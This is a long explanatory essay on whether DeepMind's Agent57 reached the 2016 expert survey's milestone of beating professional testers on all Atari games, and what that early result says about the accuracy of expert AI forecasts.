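# "Atari early": an AI milestone reached ahead of the 2016 expert survey's forecast

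## What did the 2016 survey ask about Atari games, and what did the experts answer?

In *Atari early*, a post dated 1 April for the research project AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2020) judged that AI had probably reached a milestone years ahead of expert forecasts. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had just announced that its program Agent57 beat a human benchmark score on all 57 of the Atari video games commonly used to compare game-playing programs. Grace had helped run a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, and their median (middle-ranked) answer was that such a feat had a 10% chance of being feasible by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026.

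### Atari games as a test of general learning

The Atari 2600 is a home game console from 1977 with a joystick, a single button and 128 bytes of working memory. It became a testing ground for AI after *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that connects a program to an emulated console. The program receives the screen image, picks one of 18 joystick actions, and gets the change in score as its reward.

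Bellemare and colleagues wanted to measure general competence, the ability to do well at many tasks without an engineer adapting the program to each one. A handful of test problems can't measure that, because researchers end up fitting their methods to those problems. The tasks have to vary widely, each has to be interesting enough to resemble something a program might meet in practice, and someone other than the experimenter should have made them. Atari games meet all these requirements well. There are over 500 of them, from shooters to puzzles, and their designers were trying to challenge human players. The hardware also keeps the games fairly simple. Bellemare and colleagues thought a program could become competent across the whole range in a short time, but only with new breakthroughs. Their own learning programs did better than trivial strategies, such as choosing actions at random,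 on 40 of 55 games. Platform games like Montezuma's Revenge seemed to need planning far beyond what those programs could do.

DeepMind supplied a breakthrough in 2015 with the deep Q-network. The name comes from a quantity Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect from taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. A neural network takes in the pixels and puts out an estimate of Q for every available action, and the program normally plays the action with the highest estimate. After a move that earns reward r and leads to a new situation s′, training pulls the old estimate towards

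$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts the future. The program also stores its past play and keeps retraining on samples of it.

In *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's plain-language account, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) stressed that the same network design and settings handled all 49 games they tried, given only the pixels, the score and the list of actions, though each game needed its own training run from scratch. On a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%, the network scored above 75% on more than half of the games. It beat the professional on fewer. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the text of the survey's questionnaire, puts that share at 47%, which works out to 23 of the 49 games.

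Frostbite was among the failures. The player builds an igloo against the clock by jumping between drifting ice floes, then has to get safely inside it. Cold water, geese and bears are all fatal, and scoring well takes a plan with several steps. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) used the game to argue that deep networks may learn in a very different way from people. The deep Q-network trained on 924 hours of Frostbite, almost 500 times the professional's two hours of practice, but reached less than 10% of the professional's level. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched or passed the professional after at most 20 minutes of practice. Frostbite at least gives a learner points for every fresh floe, while points in Montezuma's Revenge are rare.

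But Lake and colleagues also noted in the same paper that newer variants of the deep Q-network had reached 83% and then 96% of the professional's score on Frostbite, though still with far more practice than a person needs. The 96% result came from *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang et al., 2015). Its network separately estimates how good a situation is and how much each action adds to it, which helps because at many moments in a game the choice of action makes no difference. A basic version reached human level on 42 of 57 games. A version that also chose more carefully which stored experiences to learn from had a mean score of 592% of the human level and a median of 172%.

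Those averages are of little help in answering the survey's question, which concerned *all* the games. A program can play some games several times better than a person, which raises its mean far above 100%, and still lose at a dozen others. An expert answering in May 2016 could reasonably have focused on the field's progress from 23 of 49 games to 42 of 57 in little more than a year or, just as reasonably, on the fifteen remaining games, which might need some new idea.

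### Who answered, and what they read

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS or ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning research. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them (21%) responded. The invitation offered payment and didn't mention the survey's subject, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would be no more likely than others to reply. Respondents had fewer citations than a sample of nonrespondents and averaged fewer years in the field (8.6 versus 11.1), but Grace and colleagues considered these differences small.

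The survey covered 32 milestones, which were narrow tasks such as folding laundry or translating between languages, and each respondent was asked about four of them at random. This kept the questionnaire to about 12 minutes, but each milestone would have received only about 44 answers, even if all 352 people had answered all their questions. The introduction told respondents that many questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked for their current best guesses.

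The Atari milestone read: "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge." A further sentence added that this includes games like Frostbite, which require planning towards sub-goals and had caused problems for deep Q-networks, and cited DeepMind's 2015 paper and the one by Lake and colleagues. Frostbite was the question's only example of a hard game, but the question left out the fact that the newest programs had almost caught up with the professional on it. The 47% figure appeared only in a neighbouring item, about beating novices on half of the games after 20 minutes of play. Each respondent got four tasks drawn at random, so roughly one in ten of those who got the "all Atari games" item would have seen the figure.

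Respondents had to say when the task would be "feasible". The questionnaire defined a task as feasible once at least one of the labs with the most resources could get it working in under a year if it chose to try. A milestone can therefore be reached without anyone attempting it. A successful demonstration shows that the task was feasible by that date, but it may have become feasible well before.

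### Two ways of asking, and two sets of answers

The survey asked when the task would be feasible in two ways, each with about half of the respondents. The fixed-probabilities question asked in how many years the task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The fixed-years question asked how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The methods text of the 2017 paper gives the middle value as 25 years, but the published questions and results have 20.) Both questions sample points on a curve F(t), the probability that the task is feasible by time t, so someone with a settled, consistent view would give answers that fit the same curve either way.

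AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the project's full results page, gives the following median answers for Atari, with years counted from 2016.

| Feasible by | Fixed-probabilities question | Fixed-years question |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10% | not asked |
| 2026 | 50% | 50% |
| 2031 | 90% | not asked |
| 2036 | not asked | 60% |
| 2066 | not asked | 92.5% |

The two columns agree at ten years but differ after that. If 2026 had passed without the milestone, the fixed-probabilities medians, taken at face value, would imply an 80% chance of reaching it in the next five years, while the fixed-years medians would imply a 20% chance of reaching it in the next ten. These are medians across different people, so possibly no respondent held either view, but the gap is large for two versions of what is logically the same question.

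The gap also fits a pattern in which respondents asked how likely a milestone was by a given date generally gave later forecasts than those asked when it would reach a given probability. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, gave the example of machines that can do every task. Respondents who named a date for an even chance typically put it 40 years away, while those asked for the chance within 40 years typically said 30%. In a September post, Grace (2017) counted how many of the 32 tasks the median respondent thought at least as likely as not within ten years, and got 28 with one form of the question and 16 with the other. She concluded that the guesses were not very reliable, though probably better than nothing. By 2020 she thought that the mismatch between two small groups on the Atari question was not very alarming on its own, but that a mismatch in the same direction across so many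 questions was "highly suspicious".

Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts. The 2017 paper found no clear guidance in forecasting research, so it averaged the two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which covers the third survey in the series, still combined them with equal weight for the same reason.

The figure that made the Atari result look early, a 10% chance by 2021, comes only from the fixed-probabilities question. By Grace's count, 19 people answered that question and 20 answered the fixed-years question. Fixed-probabilities questions tend to produce earlier dates, so if the fixed-years group had been asked about five years, its median might well have been below 10%.

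The individual answers also varied widely. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, tabulated the 2016 responses again for a follow-up study, with one person fewer in each group. Estimates of the time until a 50% chance of success ranged from 2 to 40 years, with the middle half of respondents between 5 and about 14. For a 10% chance, the middle half lay between 2 and about 7 years. In the fixed-years group, the stated chance of success within ten years ranged from 10% to 100%, with the middle half between 20% and 85%. Removing one respondent from the fixed-probabilities group apparently moved the median for a 90% chance from 15 years to 17.5.

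Grace called the 50% for 2026 the more robust figure, since both forms of the question produced it. That seems right, but the answers were so scattered and the groups so small that the exact match at ten years was partly luck, and probably also partly due to people choosing round numbers. The median answers were also 5, 10 and 15 years for six other milestones on AI Impacts' results page, including assembling any LEGO set and reading a text aloud as well as a voice actor. Many researchers probably gave those numbers because the tasks looked hard but within reach, rather than working out a separate timetable for each.

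### What the near-term tasks were for

The survey's best-known result is its forecast of when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The aggregate forecast, an average of curves fitted to each person's answers, gave a 10% chance of this happening within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45.

Grace and colleagues questioned whether AI experts can foresee AI progress. They cited a long-running study in which experts forecast political events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did, and acknowledged that progress dependent on scientific breakthroughs may be even harder to predict. But they also noted that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been surprisingly regular over long periods, that some measures of AI performance show similar trends, and that combining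 many predictions is usually more accurate than picking one person's at random.

Neither set of considerations settles how far to trust these experts, but the near-term milestones offered a more direct check. The aggregate forecasts put 20 of the 32 within ten years, so people could compare them with events before the longer forecast could be tested. According to the paper, these milestones would provide "ground-truth evidence about the reliability of individual experts". That was optimistic, since each respondent forecast only four of the tasks. The check works better for the group, because its answers on all 32 milestones can be assessed together.

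## Did Agent57 meet the milestone?

The survey asked when AI would outperform professional game testers on all Atari games. Agent57 beat a fixed set of human scores on 57 of them, after far more practice than any person could get in a working life. People who have examined this result disagree about whether it is close enough to count as meeting the milestone.

### How the program learns

By early 2020 the best programs scored far above people on most Atari games but learned almost nothing on a few. In Montezuma's Revenge a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points, so a program that learns only from points has nothing to learn from until then. In Skiing the player steers downhill through gates, with a five-second penalty for each gate missed. The only reward comes at the end of the run, so the program has to work out which of its earlier moves lost time.

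Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) designed Agent57 to solve both problems without doing worse on the easier games. They started from Never Give Up, an earlier DeepMind program that explored well but failed at Skiing and played Surround no better than chance.

Never Give Up adds a bonus for novelty to the points from the game. If $r^e$ is the game's reward and $r^i$ the novelty bonus, the program learns from

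$$r_j = r^e + \beta_j r^i$$

where $\beta_j$ sets how much novelty counts. A screen earns a bonus if it is unlike the screens the program has already seen in the current episode (one play of the game). If the screen has also been rare over the whole of training, the bonus can be up to five times larger. A program exploring Montezuma's Revenge therefore gets some reward for reaching a new room, even when the room holds no points.

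Agent57 learns 32 policies, or rules for choosing actions, at the same time. Each has its own $\beta$, from 0 (pure score-seeking) to 0.3 (the most exploratory), and its own discount factor γ, which is 0.99 for the most exploratory policy and 0.9999 for the pure score-seeker. A policy looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the most exploratory one looks ahead about 100 steps and the pure score-seeker about 10,000. The program picks an action every four frames, or 15 times a second, so those steps amount to about seven seconds and eleven minutes of play.

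Never Give Up used one network to estimate the value of the mixed reward, and training could become unstable when points and novelty differed greatly in scale. Agent57 has a separate network for each and adds up their estimates:

$$Q_j = Q^e + \beta_j Q^i$$

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested this change in a 15-by-15 room containing only a coin. Picking up the coin earns a point and ends the episode, so a score-seeking policy should walk straight to it, while a novelty-seeking policy should avoid it and keep wandering. As they increased the weight on novelty, the single network got worse at fetching the coin, while the pair of networks did much better. In the real games, the change raised the score on Surround from chance level to nearly perfect.

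The program also has to decide which of its 32 policies to play. Never Give Up chose among its policies uniformly at random. Agent57 uses a bandit algorithm, a method for dividing plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. It runs 256 copies of the game in parallel, and at the start of each episode every copy usually picks the policy with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_j + \sqrt{1/N_j}$$

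Here $\hat{\mu}_j$ is the average game score policy j earned in recent episodes, and $N_j$ is how often the copy used it in that period. The second term makes the copy more likely to retry rarely used policies. The copy sometimes picks at random instead, because a policy that was useless early in training may become the best one later.

The bandit matters most for Skiing, where it soon settled on a policy with a long horizon. That horizon can't be used for every game, because when the team fixed γ at 0.9999 for an older program, R2D2, training became very unstable across the full set. With the bandit, the program finds a suitable horizon for each game by itself. The last change doubled the stretch of play over which training traces the effects of earlier events, from 80 steps to 160, and mainly helped with the space game Solaris.

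### 57 out of 57, with Skiing last

Researchers put the different games on one scale with the human-normalised score:

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

The capped version counts any score above the human baseline as 100%, so very high scores on easy games can't make up for failures on others. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compared Agent57 with its predecessors and with MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans using a learned model of the game.

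| Program | Games above human baseline | Mean score | Capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | 57 | 4,766% | 100% |
| R2D2 with the bandit added | 54 | 5,462% | 96.9% |
| R2D2 | 52 | 4,622% | 94.3% |
| Never Give Up | 51 | 3,422% | 95.1% |
| MuZero | 51 | 5,662% | 89.9% |

MuZero had the best mean but the worst capped mean. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge and did far worse than random play on Skiing. Agent57 missed some of the highest scores but had no failures. On Frostbite, the survey's example of a hard game, Agent57 averaged about 541,000 points, compared with the human score of 4,335.

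It passed the human baseline on 51 games within the first 5 billion frames. Skiing came last, after 78 billion. Random play scores −17,098.1 on Skiing, the human baseline is −4,336.9, and Agent57 reached −4,202.6, so

$$\text{HNS} = \frac{-4202.6 + 17098.1}{-4336.9 + 17098.1} = \frac{12895.5}{12761.2} \approx 101\%$$

The margin is 134 points, but the paper's appendix gives a spread of ±608 around Agent57's average. Agent57's lead on Private Eye is also doubtful, with an average of 79,716 ± 29,515 against a human score of 69,571. At the console's normal 60 frames a second, 78 billion frames is about 41 years of continuous play.

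### Professional testers

Grace split the survey question into four parts. One part concerned professional testers, and she answered yes for at least 49 of the games. The human scores for those games seem to come from DeepMind's 2015 paper on the deep Q-network, in which a professional tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each, without sound, pausing or saving. Grace guessed that the other eight scores meet a similar standard. Agent57's narrowest win was on Skiing, one of those eight, so the human score it beat there is less well documented.

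Two hours is not much practice, and Grace easily found higher scores online for a few of the games. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues accepted that the baseline may understate what people can do, and cited *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019). The paper argues that human world records represent human ability better than the usual baseline, and that programs measured against those records are far from solving most Atari games. This is a good reason not to call Agent57 superhuman, but a weaker reason to reject the milestone, because the survey asked about professional testers, not record holders.

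A difference in playing time is harder to dismiss. Agent57's episodes could last 30 minutes, six times the tester's limit, and in many games a player who survives longer collects more points. On about 30% of the games, Agent57 scored no more than roughly six times the human level, and the extra time may account for part of its lead on some of those. The extra time can't explain its score on Frostbite, which was more than 100 times the human one, and makes no difference in games like Skiing that end by themselves within a few minutes.

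### No game-specific knowledge

Grace thought Agent57 passed this part too, under the likely meanings of the phrase, though she said she didn't know much about the technical details. Those details mostly support her view, because Agent57 uses the same design and settings for every game and learns from the screen and the score.

Agent57 learns each game from scratch in a separate run, so 78 billion frames of Skiing teach it only Skiing. MIT Technology Review reported the result under the verdict that the program was "still not versatile enough". That is a fair comment on general intelligence, but it doesn't apply to the survey question. The question cited the deep Q-network, which also trained on each game separately, so respondents had an example of what playing without game-specific knowledge meant. The survey also stated a limit on practice where one was intended, as in the neighbouring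 20-minute item, and the "all Atari games" item has none.

Some knowledge of the games influenced Agent57's design. Its designers knew that Skiing needs a long horizon, and they compared versions of the program on ten games picked for being difficult. None of this gave the program instructions for playing any particular game, but it leaves more doubt about whether the same program would do well on games its designers had never looked at.

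### All Atari games

There are hundreds of Atari 2600 games, and Agent57 played 57. Grace suspected that most respondents were thinking only of the usual benchmark, or at most of the games for that console. She also considered the literal reading, and guessed that a well-resourced lab could cover every Atari 2600 game within a year.

Grace's evidence was how Bellemare and colleagues built their test set in 2012. They started with the 381 games on a Wikipedia list and kept the 123 that had their own Wikipedia page, had a single-player mode, ran in the emulator, and weren't adult-themed or prototypes. They then drew 50 of these at random. Another five games in the benchmark were their training set, and she didn't know where the last two came from.

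Results on a random draw of games are strong evidence if nobody has tuned the program to those games. Suppose Agent57 would fail at six of the 123 eligible games. A random draw of 50 would miss all six only about 4% of the time, so a perfect result on the 50 would suggest that Agent57 would fail at no more than a handful of the other 73.

But researchers had spent nearly eight years improving their programs on these same games. The survey's definition of feasible allows up to a year of further work, and Grace thought it unlikely that a different selection of games would have needed such different methods that a year couldn't close the gap. She may be right, but results on the benchmark give some reason for doubt. R2D2 fell short on five of the 57 games and MuZero on six. If the remaining 73 eligible games are similar, six to eight of them would be about as difficult, and nobody designed Agent57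 with those in mind. The milestone covers all the games, so a shortfall on just one that a year's work couldn't fix would mean it wasn't met.

### Anything else wrong

Grace knew of no other problem on 1 April 2020, but suggested waiting a few weeks to see if one came up. The Skiing result is the obvious place to look for one. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues averaged six runs and reported the highest average reached during training. The maximum of a noisy curve tends to overstate a program's performance, and here the noise is large. If the ±608 is the standard deviation between runs, the average of six runs has a standard error of about 250 points, nearly twice the margin over the human score. That evidence alone would not be enough to say confidently that Agent57 plays Skiing better than the tester.

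Other results in the same paper support the claim that Agent57 met the milestone. On Skiing, R2D2 with the bandit added (−3,851), Never Give Up with the bandit (−4,052), and Agent57 with the shorter 80-step window (−4,279) all beat the human score. R2D2 with γ fixed at 0.9999 did not, scoring −4,596, contrary to a statement in the paper that it surpassed the baseline. Since the survey asked what a lab could do within a year, a thin margin in one set of runs matters less than whether the method can beat the human score at all, and it probably can.

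The testing conditions were also lenient in one respect. An emulated Atari game responds the same way every time to the same sequence of joystick moves, so a program can do well partly by memorising a sequence. To prevent this, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues had introduced "sticky actions" in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, which make the emulator sometimes repeat the previous move instead of the new one. Agent57 ran without sticky actions, though its episodes began with a random period of idling and 1% of its moves during evaluation were random.

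Independent checks were rare because few groups could afford them. Aitchison (2023) noted that of the 17 algorithms with scores for all 57 games on a public results site, only one came from a research group outside Google and DeepMind.

### Three verdicts

Grace concluded only that the task was "more likely than not" feasible by then. Zhang and colleagues' 2022 paper lists the Atari milestone as achieved because Agent57 "beat the human Atari benchmark", and doesn't discuss whether the benchmark matches the question. Two of its authors, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had also worked with Grace on the 2016 survey, so their reading is decent evidence of the question's intended meaning, though not of how 40 or so respondents understood it. Dafoe was also affiliated with DeepMind by 2022.

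Patrick Levermore (2023), who scored the 2016 forecasts in a post for the research group Rethink Priorities, marked "Beat professionals at all Atari games" as false. He counted a milestone only if an AI system had publicly reached it, which is stricter than asking whether a lab could have done so within a year. This stricter standard can't fully explain his judgment, because DeepMind had published Agent57 almost three years earlier.

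Levermore also knew about Agent57. In the comments on the forum version of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, he described asking ChatGPT to imagine watching Agent57 play Montezuma's Revenge, as a check on a different milestone. A commenter pointed out that his test was harsher than the survey's, and he agreed this was a weakness. When asked which tasks labs might have managed with a year's effort, he named four, including the Atari item with 20 minutes of play but not "all Atari games".

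The post gives no reason for the Atari verdict. The most likely reason is a literal reading of "all", since Atari has more than 57 games and no lab had publicly demonstrated the rest. That would be consistent for someone who counts only public achievements. It's a less convincing answer to the original question, which didn't require anyone to attempt the task, and no lab had much reason to train a program on hundreds more Atari games.

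Levermore also concluded that AI had advanced more slowly in game playing than the experts expected. He based this on several verdicts, including the one on Atari, so the disagreement about Atari also affects his broader conclusion.

### What later programs add

In 2022 DeepMind researchers presented MEME, a program built on Agent57 that needed about 200 times less experience to pass the human baseline on all 57 games. This cut the requirement from nearly 80 billion frames to around 400 million, or about eleven weeks of continuous play, which is still far more than the tester's two hours.

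MEME makes it much harder to attribute the perfect record to a lucky stretch on Skiing. Someone who rejects Agent57's result for that reason could still date the milestone to 2022, four years before the experts' even-odds date. But MEME came from the same laboratory and was tested on the same 57 games against the same human scores, so it doesn't rebut Levermore's verdict if that verdict rests on the word "all", and it doesn't satisfy critics who prefer world records as the standard. A lab could settle the literal question by running one of these programs, with its settings unchanged, on the eligible games that Bellemare and colleagues didn't draw, and having professional testers play the same games under the same time limit.

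Respondents most likely had in mind the standard benchmark and an ordinary professional tester. On that reading, Agent57 either met the milestone in March 2020 or was within a year's work of meeting it. Grace's "more likely than not" seems a little too cautious for that reading and about right for the literal one.

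## How early was the result, and how much can one early result show?

If Agent57 did meet the milestone, it did so in March 2020, 3.8 years after the survey and more than a year before the median respondent's date for a 10% chance. It is harder to say how far ahead it was of the date for a 50% chance, which falls in early 2025, mid-2026 or late 2033 depending on how one combines the same few dozen answers.

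### Three ways to combine the same answers

The simplest measure compares Agent57 with the median answer, which was ten years, or mid-2026. That makes Agent57 about six years early. This measure uses one number from each person's forecast and ignores the rest.

Grace and colleagues tried to use all of it. Each respondent had given three points, and the team fitted a gamma distribution to them, a type of curve that rises from 0 towards 1 over time. A gamma curve has two parameters. The shape k controls how concentrated the forecast is around its typical date, and the scale θ stretches the whole curve along the time axis. The team then averaged the n respondents' curves at each date:

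$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(t;\, k_i, \theta_i)$$

For Atari this average reaches 50% after 8.8 years, in early 2025, which makes Agent57 five years early.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to each person's answers but combined the parameters instead. They took the median k and the median θ across all respondents and drew a single curve from the two. They cited evidence that this method gives more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers. It puts the even-odds date for the 2016 Atari answers in late 2033, which makes Agent57 more than 13 years early.

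Three invented respondents show how the methods can come apart.

| Respondent | Shape k | Scale θ | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 3.5 years |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3.7 years |
| C | 5 | 6 | 28 years |

The median answer is 3.7 years, and the average of the three curves reaches 50% after 5.7 years. But the median shape is 4, from B, and the median scale is 5, from A. A curve with those parameters matches none of the three people's forecasts. It doesn't reach 50% for 18 years, though two of the three expected the event within four years.

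Something similar probably happened with Atari. Late 2033 is over 17 years after the survey, yet about three-quarters of the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance within about 14 years. The problem is clearer for the milestone on sorting unfamiliar images into classes. AI Impacts reports a median answer of 4.5 years from the fixed-probabilities group and a 50% chance within ten years from the fixed-years group, but the median parameters give late 2034. The method doesn't always have this problem. For high-level machine intelligence, it gives 2058, while averaging the curves gives about 2061. Still, of the three figures, 13 years is the least believable description of what the experts thought about Atari.

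How surprising the result was depends on how much probability the experts gave to it coming so early, as well as on how many years the forecast missed by. The methods disagree even more about that probability than about the number of years.

| Method | Even-odds date | Agent57 early by | Chance given by March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of curves | early 2025 | 5 years | about 28% |
| Median answer | mid-2026 | 6 years | about 8% |
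| Median parameters | late 2033 | 13 years | about 2% |

The percentages are estimates. The 8% comes from a straight line between zero at the time of the survey and 10% at five years. The 28% comes from a straight line between the dates when the averaged curve reaches 25% (mid-2019) and 50%. The 2% comes from a gamma curve drawn through the published quartile dates.

The result looks fairly unremarkable against the averaged forecast because the average includes the full range of expert opinion. Some respondents expected the milestone within two or three years, which raises the average probability for the early years. Someone who knew only that experts were this divided, and trusted them all equally, would have had little reason to be very surprised in March 2020, though the typical respondent would have had more.

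However, the survey's definition of "feasible" allowed up to a year of further work, so the task may already have counted as feasible in March 2019 or before. That would add a year or more to each of the three gaps and lower the 8% to about 6%. Nobody outside the laboratory, and perhaps nobody inside it, can say exactly when the task became feasible.

### What researchers expected in late 2019

Zhang and colleagues put a similar question to a new group, researchers who had published at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. Most answered between mid-September and mid-October 2019, five to six months before DeepMind's announcement. Some people were not shown every question because of a technical error, and they completed a corrected version in March 2020. Under the median-parameters method, the 36 people who forecast the Atari milestone gave it a 50% chance of being reached by 2024.

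Only months before the result, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group expected to wait two years for a 10% chance of success and four years for an even chance. In the fixed-years group, the median chance of success within one year was 10%, but the mean was 31% because at least a quarter of the group gave 60% or more. Some researchers apparently saw that AI would soon master the last games, but the median doesn't reflect their views.

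The new question also set a stricter condition, since the milestone had to be "achieved and made public", not just feasible. An earlier date for a harder event suggests that researchers had become more optimistic since 2016, and by more than the dates alone show. But other changes make the comparison less reliable. The respondents were different people, and the fixed-years question now offered 1, 5 and 10 years instead of 10, 20 and 50, which may have drawn their attention to the near future.

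The size of the shift again depends on the method. Using median parameters makes the even-odds date more than nine years earlier, moving it from late 2033 to early 2024, while averaging the curves makes it only about two years earlier, moving it from 2025 to 2023. To test whether chance could explain the shift, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly shuffled respondents between the two surveys and checked how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones. This was very rare when they measured the difference by the total gap between the curves over a century (p = 0.0012). It was less rare when they used the largest gap at any single date (p = 0.08, above the usual 5% threshold). Both tests compared median-parameters curves, so whatever distortion put the 2016 date so late affects both. Researchers probably became more optimistic about Atari between the surveys, but it is doubtful that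 their expectations shifted by nine years.

The team also went back to the 2016 respondents. Only three had forecast Atari on both occasions, too few to say much about changing views. In 2016, one of the three had given even odds of reaching the milestone within two years and another within three, and both forecasts were slightly too early.

### What one early result could show

A simplified numerical example gives a rough idea of how much a result like this should change someone's trust in the experts. Suppose there are only two possibilities, and they start out equally likely. Either the experts are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, or everything takes half as long as they think.

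Take the median answers and join them with straight lines. If the experts are well calibrated, the chance of reaching the milestone within 3.8 years is about 8%. If they are too slow by a factor of two, the real chance at 3.8 years is the one they gave for about 7.7 years:

$$10\% + \frac{7.7-5}{5}\times 40\% \approx 31\%$$

The early result is about four times as likely if the experts are too slow. Bayes' rule then gives

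$$P(\text{too slow} \mid \text{early}) = \frac{0.31}{0.31+0.08} \approx 80\%$$

Raising the probability that the experts are too slow from 50% to 80% is a large change for one video-game result. If their forecast is the average of their curves instead of the median answers, the probability rises only to just over 60%, because the chance of a result this early is then about 28% if the experts are not too slow and 45% if they are.

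Both calculations also assume that someone singled out Atari before knowing how it would turn out. The survey had 32 milestones, and people are likely to write about the one that makes news. Suppose that all 32 were like Atari and independent of each other, and that an observer would have written about any that came this early. What the observer has then learned is that at least one did. With well-calibrated experts the chance of that is

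$$1-(1-0.077)^{32} \approx 92\%$$

and with experts who are too slow it is over 99.9%. The probability that the experts are too slow rises from 50% to only 52%. The same event in the same month is strong evidence or almost none, depending on how it came to someone's attention.

Grace had helped write the questions, saw that one of the milestones had probably been reached, and reported it. She didn't search the 32 milestones for the most embarrassing result, but in early 2020 reporting any resolved milestone had nearly the same effect, because a milestone can resolve early before it can resolve late. In AI Impacts' table of fixed-probabilities medians, only one of the 32 even-odds dates, the three-year date for winning the World Series of Poker, had passed by March 2020. Each of the other 31 milestones could only be early or still open. Slow ones produce no announcement and don't count as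 late until their dates pass. The first few results from any long-range survey will therefore tend to make the forecasters look too cautious, even if they are exactly right on average.

### What the illustration leaves out

This calculation depends most on the assumption that the milestones are independent. Progress on many of them depends on the same things, such as faster hardware, larger budgets and better ways of training neural networks. If all 32 milestones moved together perfectly, choosing among them would make no difference, and an early Atari result would again raise the probability that the experts are too slow to 80%. Partial dependence is more plausible. If the milestones behaved like eight independent groups, for example, the chance of at least one early group would be about 47% with well-calibrated experts and 95% with slow ones, and an early result would raise the probability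 to about two-thirds.

There is some sign of such groups. Besides his verdict on games, Levermore judged that by early 2023 AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in text and coding, and slower in robotics. The early Atari result would then be a guide mainly to other games, and a poor one if his verdict on them is right.

If one shared cause, such as an unexpected surge of investment, brings many milestones forward, a dozen early results may be little better evidence about the experts' judgment than a single one. Such correlation also makes the count of milestones harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues simulated how many of the milestones should have resolved by January 2022 and got an average of about four, with a range of one to seven, compared with the two they counted. Their simulation drew each milestone separately. If milestones tend to arrive together, the true range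 is wider, and the count is weaker evidence about whether the forecasts were good.

The 32 milestones also weren't much like Atari. The median respondent gave the poker milestone a 50% chance of being reached within three years, but gave publishable mathematical theorems the same chance only within fifty, so an early result was much more likely for some tasks than others.

Another possibility, besides "well calibrated" and "too slow by half", is that experts have the right dates on average but are too sure of them. Very early and very late results would then both be common, and one early result would look the same as it does for experts who are too slow. Only late results, or their absence, can distinguish these two cases, and hardly any late results could have arrived by 2020.

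### A forecast from the trend line

Outside the survey, Miles Brundage, a researcher in AI policy, also forecast Atari scores in 2016. In April he plotted the best scores that any one program had achieved across the games, then extended the trend as a straight line and as an exponential curve. On 19 May, while the survey was still open, he suggested that the best median score across games would be around 190% to 250% of the human level by the end of the year.

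In January 2017, Brundage judged his first forecast about right, since the results in two new DeepMind papers fell near the bottom and top of his range. A year later he applied a stricter standard. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) put the best median score of 2016 at roughly 150%, or 250% with settings tuned for each game. Judged against the score without tuning, his first forecast was too high.

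For 2017 he attached probabilities:

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best median score of 300–500% | 80% | true |
| Best median score of 400–500% | 60% | true |
| Best mean score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | true |
| Above 120% of the professional's score on Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | false |
| Much less data needed to learn the games | 70% | true |

Ape-X settled the two median forecasts. It reached a median score of 434% by having many copies play at once and send their most useful experiences to a central learner, and it used far more computing power than earlier programs. Brundage asked Marc Bellemare, who had helped create the Atari benchmark, to check his verdicts. Bellemare thought that none of the score forecasts would have come true on equal computing power, and that results like Ape-X's partly reflect the resources available to researchers. The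 best median Brundage could find at roughly the 2016 level of resources was 223%.

Bellemare's objection matters to anyone measuring progress in ideas, but the survey question was explicitly about the best-resourced labs, so respondents had to forecast budgets as well as algorithms. Growth in computing is one plausible reason their forecast was too late, since Agent57 needed billions of frames, but nobody asked them how much growth they had assumed.

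Brundage's record doesn't show that a trend line would have dated the milestone better. He forecast averages one year ahead, while the survey asked about every game, up to decades ahead. In 2017 the averages kept rising, but Montezuma's Revenge stayed unsolved. Extending the pre-survey rise from 47% to 74% of games in a straight line would have given a date of about 2017 for all the games, three years too early. The experts had good reason to be cautious about the last few games, but they were too cautious.

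Brundage did only moderately well, even with a measurable trend and a short horizon. Across all his 2017 forecasts, including those on other subjects, the average squared difference between his stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not) was 0.22. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Afterward, he trusted short-term AI forecasts, including his own, a little less.

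In 2020 Grace was similarly careful about the survey. She found it exciting to see near-term forecasts resolve, but wrote of the Atari result that "we should probably wait for a few more before reading much into it". She thought StarCraft and reading text aloud might soon provide more evidence.

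## How have the survey's other forecasts turned out?

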